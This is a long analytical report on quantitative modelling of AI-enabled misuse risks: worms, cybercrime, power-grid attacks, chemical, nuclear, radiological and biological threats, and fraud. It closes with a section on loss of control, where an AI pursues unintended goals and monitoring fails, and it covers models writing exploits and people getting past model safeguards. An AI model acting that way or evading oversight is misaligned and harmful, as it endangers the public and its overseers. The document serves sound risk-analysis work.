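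The history also suggests that better software security usually prevents such attacks. A dataset compiled by Tom Johansmeyer lists 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. Individual hackers released many of the early ones. Software companies then improved their email filters and security updates, and the only worms listed since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya. Both appeared within three months of a public leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

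Halstead and Righetti call the crucial tools "elite exploits". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite exploit works on more than 10 million computers, needs no action from the user, and gives the attacker at least administrator-level control. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on the one behind both worms, and brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for such code. Attackers also face other obstacles. The leaked tools were free to everyone, yet no lone hacker or criminal gang turned them into a comparable worm before most computers had been updated.

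The model's three factors are capability, willingness and damage. Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker of a given class could build both the exploit and the worm. Willingness is the chance that at least one member of the class would release a worm in a given year if able to. The table uses the authors' own estimates, which assume no further progress in AI, and its last column is the product of the other two.

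| Attacker | Capability | Willingness | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | About 0% | 99% | About 0% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 0.01% | 85% | 0.01% |
| Team of ten, such as a criminal gang | 2% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Capable state, such as North Korea | 33% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Leading state, such as Russia | 95% | 3% | 2.9% |

If *p* is the annual chance for each class, the chance of at least one attack is

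1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅) ≈ 4%

Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected cost of the year's first major worm. The model excludes later worms because the first might prompt either better defences or imitators, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

Among roughly a million hobbyists, someone would almost certainly try to create a worm, but none of them has the skill. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism by lone attackers, by contrast, tens of thousands of biologists could make a virus, but hardly any would try. A test of whether AI can supply the missing skill is therefore better evidence of the risk from worms than a laboratory trial is of the risk from bioterrorism.

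The model probably understates the effect of AI on large groups because of how it combines capability and willingness. Suppose AI makes a quarter of professional hackers capable of building an elite exploit, and ten of them would be willing to use it. The model multiplies by 25%, the chance that a given hacker is capable. But the chance that at least one of the ten is capable is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Halstead and Righetti assume for simplicity that everyone in a class has the same ability, and write that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

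The damage factor is also unsettled. Their review of the evidence gives a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, but their calculation for survey respondents starts the range at $1 billion. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is $39 billion in the review and $12 billion in the calculation. This threefold difference is about as large as the AI effect the model is meant to measure.

### The worm survey

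Halstead and Righetti also ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, choosing the cybersecurity experts largely because they were easy to reach. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters answered again in a second round that winter, but only four experts did. Respondents received a 16-page briefing that left out Halstead and Righetti's estimates, so they were less likely to anchor on those estimates than the reviewers of Righetti's bioterrorism model were. Respondents did not discuss their answers with each other.

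Respondents answered questions about 2026 under two scenarios. In the baseline, AI made no further progress. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 found that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Respondents were also told to assume that the developer had published the model's weights without safeguards.

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
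|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, baseline | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, with the AI capability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with the AI capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled in both groups. The report gives the rise in expected damage as twofold to fivefold.

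The multipliers are more believable than the dollar amounts. Two worms caused some $11 billion of damage in about 16 years, which is less than $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti call the respondents' baselines of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible. A few extreme answers could account for much of the excess. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion a year, although Halstead and Righetti doubt that a worm could do even $200 billion of damage. Applying a threefold to fivefold increase to a baseline of $1 billion gives $2 billion to $4 billion of extra damage a year. The three-factor model gives roughly $1 billion to $10 billion.

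The survey also allows a rare comparison between splitting a risk into factors and asking for the total directly. Combining the superforecasters' median answers on capability and willingness gives a 26% annual chance of a major worm. If damage follows a lognormal distribution over the $1 billion to $150 billion range, just over half of these worms would cost at least $10 billion, so the annual chance of one that bad is about 14%. When asked for this chance directly, the superforecasters said 5%. NotPetya is the only worm since 2009 that may have cost that much, a rate of about 6% a year, so the direct answer is closer to the historical rate.

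Much of the gap comes from criminal gangs. The superforecasters' factors imply an 11% chance each year that a gang releases a destructive worm, but no gang is known to have done so. The comparison is weaker because the superforecasters gave the two sets of answers months apart, and because multiplying medians may not reproduce any one person's view. Still, it is a reason to check a product of factors against history before trusting it.

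As with the virology forecasts, the threefold increase is only partly causal, because some respondents reasoned that if AI could help lone hackers this much, it would probably have strengthened gangs and states too.

Respondents also compared two alternatives to publishing the weights. In one, the developer kept the model private and trained it to refuse requests for exploits. In the other, selected defenders got an unrestricted version four months before everyone else. The median respondent in each group expected both policies to reduce the risk, but individual answers varied widely. Several people doubted that four months would be long enough to fix the flaws, and some thought publishing the weights afterwards would cancel much of the benefit.

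Halstead and Righetti propose using the same approach for other cyber threats and for CBRN weapons, with larger surveys and better data on damage. They would also show future respondents their own estimates, which would make disagreements easier to understand but bring back the anchoring problem. Collecting answers both before and after revealing the estimates would be better.

### SaferAI's nine models

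The worm model follows one threat through one main bottleneck. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, SaferAI covered a wider range of attackers and crimes:

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Phishing, or tricking people with false messages |
| Lone professionals | Stealing data for extortion; selling access to companies' networks |
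| Criminal gangs | Flooding websites with traffic; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| Capable states | Sabotaging small infrastructure sites; sabotaging large ones |
| Leading states | Espionage |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs to examine whether AI helps attackers move on to larger, better-defended targets. All nine models measure harm in dollars.

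SaferAI estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. It split the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 categories, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. For each scenario, the team kept only the categories in which failure would stop the attack. It estimated one probability of success for each category and assumed the attacker had to succeed in all of them.

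Under this assumption, modest help at every step can greatly increase an attack's chance of success. If an attack has eight steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 17% of the time. Raising each step to 90% increases that to 43%. The assumption leaves out the possibility that a real attacker repeats a step several times or gets only part of what they wanted, since only complete success counts in the model.

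To link these steps to AI capabilities, the team considered two dozen benchmarks and chose Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them, and a model has to find, exploit or fix a flaw. The team used BountyBench mainly for steps that involve exploiting real systems, and Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools.

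Neither benchmark tests deception, so the phishing estimates assume that a model's skill with code indicates how well it can deceive people. SaferAI acknowledges this gap, and it matters most for the hobbyist scenario because that attack consists mostly of deception.

The models gave these results:

- In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk.
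- The estimates rose much further for a system that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks.
- All four factors contributed to the increase, and none was the main driver across the scenarios.
- AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and doing the final damage.
- Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more.

SaferAI rightly advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The AI estimates for eight of the nine risk models come from simulated experts, whose figures for the ransomware scenario were sometimes far below the human experts'. Agreement between the risk models is also weak evidence, because the same language model produced most of the estimates. The broad finding that AI can increase both the number of attacks and their success rate is plausible, but the ranking of steps could easily change with a different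 panel or a test of deception.

The baselines are also uncertain. SaferAI takes most of its baseline figures from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. It then calculates the risk if every attacker in a scenario has full access to a model's dangerous capabilities. The difference between the two is closer to an upper limit on the risk that level of AI could add than to a forecast for next year, because some criminals will still not use it and safeguards will stop others.

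### Plenty of incidents, but no agreed cost

A baseline can be hard to set even when there are many incidents. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) compared 27 estimates of the annual worldwide cost of cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The estimates differ partly because many victims never report a crime, researchers disagree about what counts as cybercrime, and security companies get publicity from large figures.

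Estimates for a single attack can vary almost as much. Halstead and Righetti found figures from $500 million to $30 billion for one 2003 worm, SoBig, all from the same congressional hearing. For NotPetya, they rely mainly on a study that counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion in lost revenue at businesses further down their supply chains. The lost revenue overstates the total loss if customers bought from competitors instead. The study also left out Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three quarters of the infections. A separate calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's estimate gives only $2.6 billion.

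To get a better total, Lukosiute and colleagues combined three sources:

| Cost | Evidence | Annual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken from individuals | A US survey of victims, scaled to the world | $200 billion |
| Money taken from businesses, and the cost of responding | A UK government survey, scaled to the world | $200 billion |
| Prevention | Global spending on cybersecurity | $100 billion |

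The total is about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes online fraud, partly because criminals often use stolen data to commit it. It excludes costs such as stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations, which are even harder to measure.

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20% increase from AI would add $100 billion, which some companies treat as a threshold for extra safeguards. A 2% increase would add $10 billion. Because the baseline is so uncertain, the increase needed to add $100 billion could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

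The extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year in the worm model is equivalent to a 0.2% to 2% rise in the $500 billion annual cost of ordinary cybercrime. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, Halstead gives the modest historical damage from cyberattacks as one reason his team is relatively calm about catastrophic attacks. The $500 billion total doesn't contradict him, since it includes fraud and routine security spending. But it suggests that most of the money AI costs victims could come from many small crimes rather than from a catastrophic attack.

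Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that cybercrime data are too poor to detect a gradual increase caused by AI. That is clearly true of total losses, because the interval around the estimate is $900 billion wide, too wide to show a 20% rise. Trends may be easier to measure than totals, since a survey that misses half of all losses every year can still show that losses have risen by 20%. It is harder to show that AI caused the rise, because criminals also respond to changes in cryptocurrency, policing and the economy.

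They suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in staffing at fraud operations. These could help estimate individual factors, though they would not give a dollar figure. One such factor is the share of attackers who use AI, which SaferAI's models currently set at 100%.

If companies respond to AI by spending an extra $20 billion on security, and this prevents $20 billion of losses, the total cost of cybercrime stays the same even though criminals are stealing less. Analysts should therefore report losses and security spending separately before estimating what AI has changed.

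### A blackout 10,000 times worse than any so far

For some cyber scenarios, past attacks give very little guidance on how often an attack might succeed. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Matthew van der Merwe, GovAI, July 2026) estimates that an attack causing $100 billion in damage would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is some 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a power grid so far.

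Van der Merwe examined two broad routes: damaging essential equipment and causing a blackout that spreads and persists. In both, the main obstacle is organising many different skills at once against dozens or even hundreds of targets, rather than a single bottleneck like the elite exploit. A benchmark for any one of those skills would therefore be a poor measure of the overall risk.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives related reasons why cyber operations have seldom had broad, lasting effects. Attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, work within complicated secrecy rules and assemble enough experts. AI agents could help most directly with the shortage of experts. It is less clear that they could predict how a whole power grid would behave, because nobody can rehearse an attack on the real one.

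Greater capability might not raise the risk from leading states much, since some of them may already be able to carry out such an attack. A senior US energy official told Semafor that hackers have probably already entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and are waiting for a time of their choosing. If so, the lack of a major blackout may reflect governments' intentions more than their abilities.

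In that case, an analyst should estimate peace and war separately. Halstead and Righetti did something similar for worms. They multiplied a 0.4% to 4% annual chance of war between leading cyber powers by a 20% to 50% chance that one would release a destructive worm during the war, which gave 0.1% to 2% a year. The same split would suit attacks on the power grid, where fear of retaliation restrains states in peacetime and AI can do little to change that.

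GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards. By the time AI could enable less-skilled attackers to cause such a blackout, it would probably pose worse dangers elsewhere. A $10 billion attack looks much easier and may be a more useful threshold. It would also be less of a departure from past attacks, though still a large one.

### How the problem differs from biology

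Common cybercrimes give forecasters much faster feedback than epidemics do. An analyst can predict next year's ransomware payments, compare the forecast with the result and adjust the model. Forecasts of large worms remain difficult to test. If one forecaster puts the annual chance of a large worm at 12% and another at 5%, it would take about 40 years without a large worm to shift the odds between them by a factor of 20. That is much shorter than the 250 years in the similar example about epidemics, but still too slow to guide decisions about AI.

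Defenders can also respond much faster to a software flaw than to a new disease. When a software company learns of a flaw, it can send a correction, or patch, to millions of computers. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of widely used software now install a patch within two weeks to three months. Vaccines take longer to reach most of the world's population.

AI can help attackers find flaws and write exploits, and it can help developers find the same flaws and write patches. But users still have to install the patches, and AI does less to speed that up. In a hypothetical example, half of the remaining vulnerable computers are updated every ten days. If an attacker needs 60 days to turn a newly published patch into a working attack, fewer than 2% of the computers that were originally vulnerable are still exposed. If AI cuts that time to one day, 93% are still exposed.

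The risk from a new AI system may rise for a few months and then fall. Halstead and Righetti expect the greatest danger within about three months of release, and regard the longer-term effect as uncertain. Developers could eventually use AI to remove flaws from software before they sell it, leaving attackers fewer to find. A single forecast for the whole year hides this pattern. Separate forecasts for the first three months and the following nine would be more useful.

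### What AI could do by late 2026

In the worm survey, the median expert expected the capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the report's summary, though its results section gives dates one year later for each. In April 2026, after the survey, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits from known flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts on the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti wrote that they could not rule out that a model this capable would meet their condition if anyone could download it without safeguards.

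Capabilities have advanced further since then. UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. They worked without human help and did original security research. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weakness, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken into it.

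This is strong evidence that AI can carry out long attacks, but it doesn't show that the survey's condition has been met. Breaking into one network is different from writing an exploit that works on 10 million computers. The models also had extra starting access because of a setup error, and nobody was defending the network. UK AISI had switched off the safeguards, whereas the survey assumed that anyone could obtain a model without them.

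The result goes beyond the survey's condition in one respect. The survey asked how many moderately skilled hackers AI could help, but if a model works alone, the hacker's skill matters less than getting access to the model and getting past its safeguards. The analyst would then replace the share of hackers who could develop an exploit with the share who could get past the safeguards, which the survey did not estimate.

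The test is also relevant to estimating the number of attempts, because the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The worm study and SaferAI both use a scale of attackers in which a lone professional can spend up to $10,000 on an operation, enough for about 60 such runs. Forecasters who still assume that one hacker works for weeks on each target will probably underestimate the number of attempts.

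Both published baselines leave out recent progress in AI, so neither describes the present. But applying the survey's threefold increase would assume that an unrestricted model is already available to everyone. An updated survey should describe current models and cover three situations: safeguards that mostly work, safeguards that determined criminals can defeat, and a comparable model that anyone can download.

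SaferAI's models need updating as well. Their highest estimates are for a system that can solve every task in the two benchmarks, and a system that breaks into a hardened network unaided is probably near or beyond that level. As with any saturated benchmark, those estimates are now better treated as a minimum. The next test should include active defenders, because the latest result provides less evidence about detection than about any other obstacle to an attack.

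## Applying the method to chemical, radiological, nuclear and other threats

Worms and epidemics are very different threats, but they suit the method for the same reasons. Before modelling another threat in this way, an analyst should check that it has:

- **A definable harmful event.** A virus either causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths or it doesn't, so forecasters know what they are estimating.
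- **Countable actors.** Rough figures exist for criminal gangs and for biologists with doctorates.
- **Steps that experts can judge separately.** A virologist can estimate the chance of success in the laboratory without knowing much about the police.
- **Evidence for a baseline.** Past attacks are best, but a reference class may be enough.

If only the baseline is missing, the analyst may still be able to estimate whether AI would double the risk or multiply it by ten. But if the event can't be defined, forecasters may be answering different questions, in which case their combined forecast would mean little.

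Murray and colleagues designed SaferAI's method for all the risks that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls systemic: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control of AI. When they published it, they had tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, and they expected it to need some adaptation for other domains. They do not claim that it covers diffuse harms that build up over time through a chain of effects, such as job losses.

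### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons have the most extensive record of past use among CBRN weapons. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* lists 565 events involving violent non-state actors from 1990 to 2020. Chemical agents were involved in 434, biological agents in 123, radiological agents in 57 and nuclear agents in 18. Some events involved more than one kind. Terrorists have also done more harm with chemicals than with biological or radiological weapons, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a review for the US Department of Defense.

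Most chemical attacks are small. *Modeling and Risk Analysis of Chemical Terrorist Attacks*, which models such attacks as a network of linked probabilities, cites US government figures for 239 attacks between 1950 and 2005 that killed an average of seven people each. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* reports that a campaign of 15 attacks in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 killed 115 people, or about eight per attack. Some of these were truck bombings, so the explosions may have caused many of the deaths.

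*Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) counts 353 incidents worldwide, or about seven a year. If each killed seven people, they would cause roughly 50 deaths a year. To add 1,000 deaths a year, AI would have to make chemical attacks about twenty times as frequent or twenty times as deadly.

That baseline is less reliable than it looks, because the number of incidents peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020 and 2021. Nearly half of the incidents in the Middle East and North Africa happened in 2016 and 2017. The frequency seems to depend heavily on particular wars and armed groups, so an analyst setting a baseline for next year needs to forecast conflict more than developments in chemistry.

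An average of seven deaths also gives little information about the worst attacks. A 1% annual chance of an attack that killed 5,000 people would add 50 expected deaths a year and double the total. Murray and colleagues admit that their procedure probably underestimates risks like this, where a few extreme events cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling the extremes separately.

Chemical weapons need at least two threat scenarios. The first is an attack using whatever industrial chemicals are available, which US agencies told the National Academies' committee is the main way terrorists misuse chemicals. AI would add little here because the attackers already have what they need, though it might encourage more people to try. The second is a group trying to make a nerve agent, for which the committee calls the technical barriers extremely high. AI could make a larger difference to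 those barriers, but there are far fewer past cases to learn from. Pooling the two scenarios would combine a baseline drawn mostly from small attacks with an AI effect that applies mainly to rare ones.

Sabotage of a chemical plant would need a third model. The main obstacle is access to the plant. Industrial accidents can show how much harm a release might cause. In 1984, for example, a plant in Bhopal, India, released more than 40 tons of toxic gas.

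The record of attacks also depends on how well the authorities have stopped them. Most publicly reported chemical plots in the United States between the 1970s and the mid-2010s failed, and the committee gives the FBI and its partners much of the credit, but it warns that a lack of attacks does not by itself prove that intelligence agencies are succeeding. A federal programme to secure chemical facilities had lapsed when the committee wrote, so a baseline drawn from the programme's active years could be too low for years without it.

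The committee wants the government to revise its official risk assessments because national strategy has shifted from terrorism towards competition with other great powers. New assessments would be useful, but a change of strategy is an odd reason to reorder the risks, because an assessment meant to guide strategy should come before it. The shift may change what the government wants to spend without changing how many people are likely to attempt a chemical attack.

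### Two nuclear models with very different answers

Nuclear terrorism has a definable event, a small number of possible actors and steps that experts can discuss separately, but there has been no completed attack to use as a baseline. Two researchers multiplied probabilities in much the same way, yet their estimates differ by a factor of tens of thousands or more.

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, offers one plausible set of numbers and invites readers to substitute their own. He assumes two capable terrorist groups, each with a 30% chance of trying to get a bomb or nuclear material in a given year, so there are 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt takes one of four routes:

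| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with help from insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20% chance of getting the bomb or material. Bunn then gives the group a 40% chance of turning what it has into a working weapon and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it:

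20% × 40% × 70% = 5.6% per attempt

1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 3.4% a year

Over ten years this comes to 29%, which by coincidence is also the average estimate for a nuclear attack in the Lugar survey. Bunn puts the damage from an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss is about $1.17 trillion a decade.

Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, lists 20 barriers that a group would have to overcome. If it has a 50% chance at each one, which he considers absurdly generous, its chance of overcoming all of them is 1 in 1,048,576. With a one-in-three chance at each, this falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion. Both are far lower than Bunn's figure of 1 in 18.

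The disagreement at each step is smaller than those totals suggest. An 87% chance of success at each of 20 barriers would give Bunn's 5.6%. It would be hard to show from evidence that a group's chance of, for example, keeping its members loyal is 50% rather than 87%, yet over 20 barriers that difference changes the result by a factor of almost 60,000.

Mueller's 50% is also not as generous as he says, because the result depends on how finely he divides the task. He points out that he could have split one of his barriers into three. At 50% each, that would have cut the overall chance to a quarter, although the attack would be no harder. If an analyst splits a step, the chance of passing each part has to rise to compensate. Bunn's broad steps could instead make the estimate too high, since someone who estimates a 40% chance of building a weapon may not have thought about everything that could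 go wrong.

The barriers are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose one group in 100 is very capable and has a 90% chance of overcoming each barrier, while the other 99 do slightly worse than average. The average chance at each barrier can still be 50%, but the chance that a randomly chosen group overcomes all 20 is about 1 in 800, because the capable group is likely to do well at each one. Mueller acknowledges that the barriers may be related, but replies that even a thousandfold correction would only raise his lower estimate to 1 in 3.5 million. Including the same capable group would raise his original lower estimate by a factor of about four million.

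Bunn's numbers have problems too. He counts three to six known attempts to acquire nuclear weapons or material in 15 years, which implies a 10% to 20% annual chance for each of two groups, but he uses 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Using 15% instead would lower the annual risk from 3.4% to 1.7%. There is also no confirmed case of terrorists getting insiders to steal nuclear material, the route that accounts for almost half of his 20%.

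The absence of an attack since 2006 is only modest evidence for Mueller's estimate over Bunn's. Twenty years without an attack had about a 50% chance of happening if Bunn is right and a nearly 100% chance if Mueller is right, so they shift the odds towards Mueller by a factor of two. They are much stronger evidence against higher estimates, such as 20% a year, which would have made 20 years without an attack only about 1% likely. Jeffrey Lewis criticised a claim of 20% a year on the blog Arms Control Wonk in 2007 and suggested a figure ten times lower, given how hard the material is to get.

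The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) found that direct evidence is fundamentally lacking and that expert judgement is often the only source of information about parts of the risk. It concluded that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones. It also recommended using risk analysis for narrower questions, such as how reliably a detector at a border crossing would pick up a given level of radiation.

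Bunn's model can be used in this way to compare policies. He considers a counterterrorism effort that removes 20% of the groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed, and reports that the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 9.4%. The 9.4% appears to be a mistake. His calculation uses the 3.4% annual risk instead of the 5.6% chance of success per attempt, and correcting this gives 15%. He also considers better security that halves the success rate of thefts, makes black-market purchases 40% less likely to work and discourages a fifth of attempts. His equations give a ten-year risk of 14% for this policy, so the two are about equally effective, whereas the printed 9.4% would make counterterrorism look clearly better.

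### What AI could change about a nuclear attack

A terrorist group can't produce the nuclear material for a bomb itself, and an AI system can't supply it, which limits how much AI could increase the risk in Bunn's model. If an AI system raised the chance of building a working weapon from 40% to 100%, the annual risk would rise from 3.4% to about 8.7%. To increase the risk further, AI would have to affect another factor, most likely the number of attempts, because Bunn expects groups to try more often when they think they can succeed.

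In Mueller's model, an AI system that removed three technical barriers would raise the chance of success eightfold, but only to about 1 in 130,000 per attempt. The two models differ in the relative effect of AI as well as the absolute risk. The effect is larger in Mueller's model because his 50% barriers leave more room for improvement. So even a relative estimate depends on how the analyst divided up the task.

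A group without nuclear material cannot build a nuclear weapon, however good its technical advice is. Testing an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons can therefore inform only part of the estimate, and the security of nuclear material deserves more attention.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The National Academies treat it as a separate class of scenario from a nuclear bomb. A risk model should also estimate deaths and economic disruption separately, because the disruption could be enormous even if few people die.

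Mueller argues that fairly large increases in radiation pose no immediate danger to life, and that people near a dirty bomb could usually walk away. Cleaning up a city to current standards could still cost billions of dollars and might force millions of people to leave their homes. The US Environmental Protection Agency considers contamination unacceptable if 40 years of constant exposure would raise a person's chance of cancer by 1 in 10,000. Under the agency's assumptions, that exposure would cause 100 extra cancers among a million people, about 200,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway.

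Mueller thinks such standards are far too strict, and cites a government review from 2000 that found no conclusive scientific basis for them. But a lack of conclusive evidence does not show that low doses are harmless, and 100 cancers would be far too few to detect among 200,000 deaths. An analyst should say whether the model counts such cancers.

The economic damage depends heavily on what the government does after the attack. Suppose cleaning up a district costs $20 billion under a strict standard and $2 billion under a looser one. The expected damage from the same attack is then ten times as high under the strict standard, so the clean-up standard should be a separate factor. Evacuation can also harm people's health. Mueller reports that after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, the trauma of relocation and exaggerated fears of cancer harmed health more than the radiation did.

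An attacker still needs radioactive material, so technical advice from AI probably changes the risk less than it does in biology. AI could have more effect on how the public reacts to an attack. False reports written with AI might cause people to flee safe areas. Officials could also use AI to answer millions of questions about which areas are dangerous. The National Academies found that the social, economic and psychological effects of nuclear and radiological weapons are poorly understood, so any estimate of how AI would change the public's reaction would be mostly judgement.

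### Biological attacks by groups and states

Righetti says that biological attacks by states or larger terrorist groups need separate analysis from his model of lone attackers. His six factors would still be a useful starting point, but most would need new definitions and new evidence.

**Actors and willingness.** The number of actors (A) would become a count of groups or governments, and radicalization (R) would become the annual chance that one of them starts a weapons programme. With so few actors, each one matters a great deal. In an invented example, two groups each have a 5% chance of making a serious attempt in a given year and a 20% chance of making and releasing a virus. If one release in five causes an epidemic, as in Righetti's model, the annual risk is

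2 × 5% × 20% × 20% = 0.4%

That is more than twice his baseline for all lone attackers. If one of the groups loses interest, the estimate halves. An average rate across millions of people would not help, so the analyst would need intelligence about particular organisations.

**Laboratory and operational success.** A group can recruit people with skills its leaders lack and keep working for years, so Righetti's estimates of how soon individuals give up would not apply. But each new member might also reveal the plan. Experts should therefore estimate the whole team's chance of success, because combining separate estimates for its members would miss both effects.

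A government might avoid a contagious virus because the disease could reach its own people. If it chose an agent that doesn't spread between people, escalation (E) would no longer be a factor in the model. Deaths (D) would depend on the size of the attack, so past epidemics would be the wrong reference class.

As in the cyber models, states also need separate estimates for peacetime and wartime. AI help with basic laboratory work would matter most to a government that has no programme because it has too few specialists. Help discovering new agents could matter even to the most capable states.

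Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic would rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 6%, which is 40 times Righetti's baseline.

### Fraud and manipulation

Fraud has many actors, and its steps are easy to separate. A gang contacts people, some reply, some of those pay, and each payer loses some amount. The harm comes from millions of small events, so the analyst needs to forecast total losses rather than the chance of a single disaster. Random variation between cases largely averages out, but a small error about the typical case is multiplied across all of them. If AI lets gangs contact twice as many people and makes each person 50% more likely to pay, losses triple unless banks and potential victims become more careful.

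In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts predicted the losses from cyber-enabled crime that Americans report to the FBI. These were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, and they include other crimes as well as fraud. The median expert gave two forecasts, one for slow AI progress up to 2030 and one for rapid progress:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
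|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Many respondents expected deception with AI, including fake audio and video and personalised messages, to be a main cause of the increase.

The 52% gap in 2031 does not measure the marginal risk from AI, because AI is already a capable assistant in the slow scenario. The gap is also only partly causal, like the rise in the virology forecasts. The experts expected losses in 2026 to be $6 billion higher if progress turned out to be rapid by 2030, but progress in 2030 cannot cause fraud in 2026.

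The FBI publishes new figures every year, so the institute can soon check these forecasts. But a change in how many victims report the crime could look like a change in crime itself. A regular survey of victims would help distinguish the two.

Manipulation is harder to model because the harmful event is difficult to define. Suppose a government uses AI to spread propaganda before another country's election. Researchers could count the messages and run experiments to estimate how many people change their minds. If the propaganda reaches 10 million voters and 0.1% of them switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 20,000 votes. This changes the winner only if the candidate who gains votes would otherwise have lost by less than that. The harm therefore depends on how close the election is as well as how many votes change, so identical campaigns could cause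 very different amounts of harm.

An analyst could choose an outcome that is easier to observe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the ten largest economies a published democracy index would class as authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are in that category now. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two more will join them. Forecasters can agree on whether this has happened, but it could also result from surveillance, censorship, repression or political changes unrelated to AI, so the forecast doesn't show how much of the experts' worry is about manipulation.

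For now, the method suits the early steps of manipulation, such as how many people a campaign reaches and how many it persuades, better than the damage to a democracy. SaferAI's claim that the method covers manipulation is reasonable for a specific campaign with a stated aim, but much less so for a general loss of trust in what people read.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people fail to stop it. This isn't misuse, because it doesn't require a human attacker who intends harm. SaferAI includes it in its method, but Murray and colleagues note that it has no baseline in the usual sense. The risk would be zero without AI, so all of it counts as marginal risk.

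That makes the subtraction easy, but the rest of the estimate is hard because there are no attackers to count and no record of crimes from before the technology existed. An analyst could instead compare a new AI system with the one it replaces, or the same system with and without a safeguard. The factors might be the number of settings in which the system could do serious damage, the chance that it would try, the chance that monitoring would fail, and the harm that would result.

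Counting copies of an AI system as separate attackers would be a serious mistake, because the copies share the same training. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a dangerous tendency its developer missed. Then there is roughly a 99% chance that no copy has the tendency and a 1% chance that all of them do. If each copy instead had an independent 1% chance, about 10,000 would be dangerous. The expected number is the same in both cases, but in the first, a million copies could act in similar ways at once, and safeguards that can handle a few faulty copies might fail.

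Capability tests are also less informative about loss of control. A hacking benchmark helps to estimate what criminals could do with a model because we know that criminals already want to break into computers. For loss of control, forecasters also have to estimate whether the model itself would try, which a hacking benchmark doesn't measure. The method can help people state their disagreements about this risk, but its numerical estimates deserve less confidence than those for any other threat SaferAI hopes to cover.

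### How the threats compare

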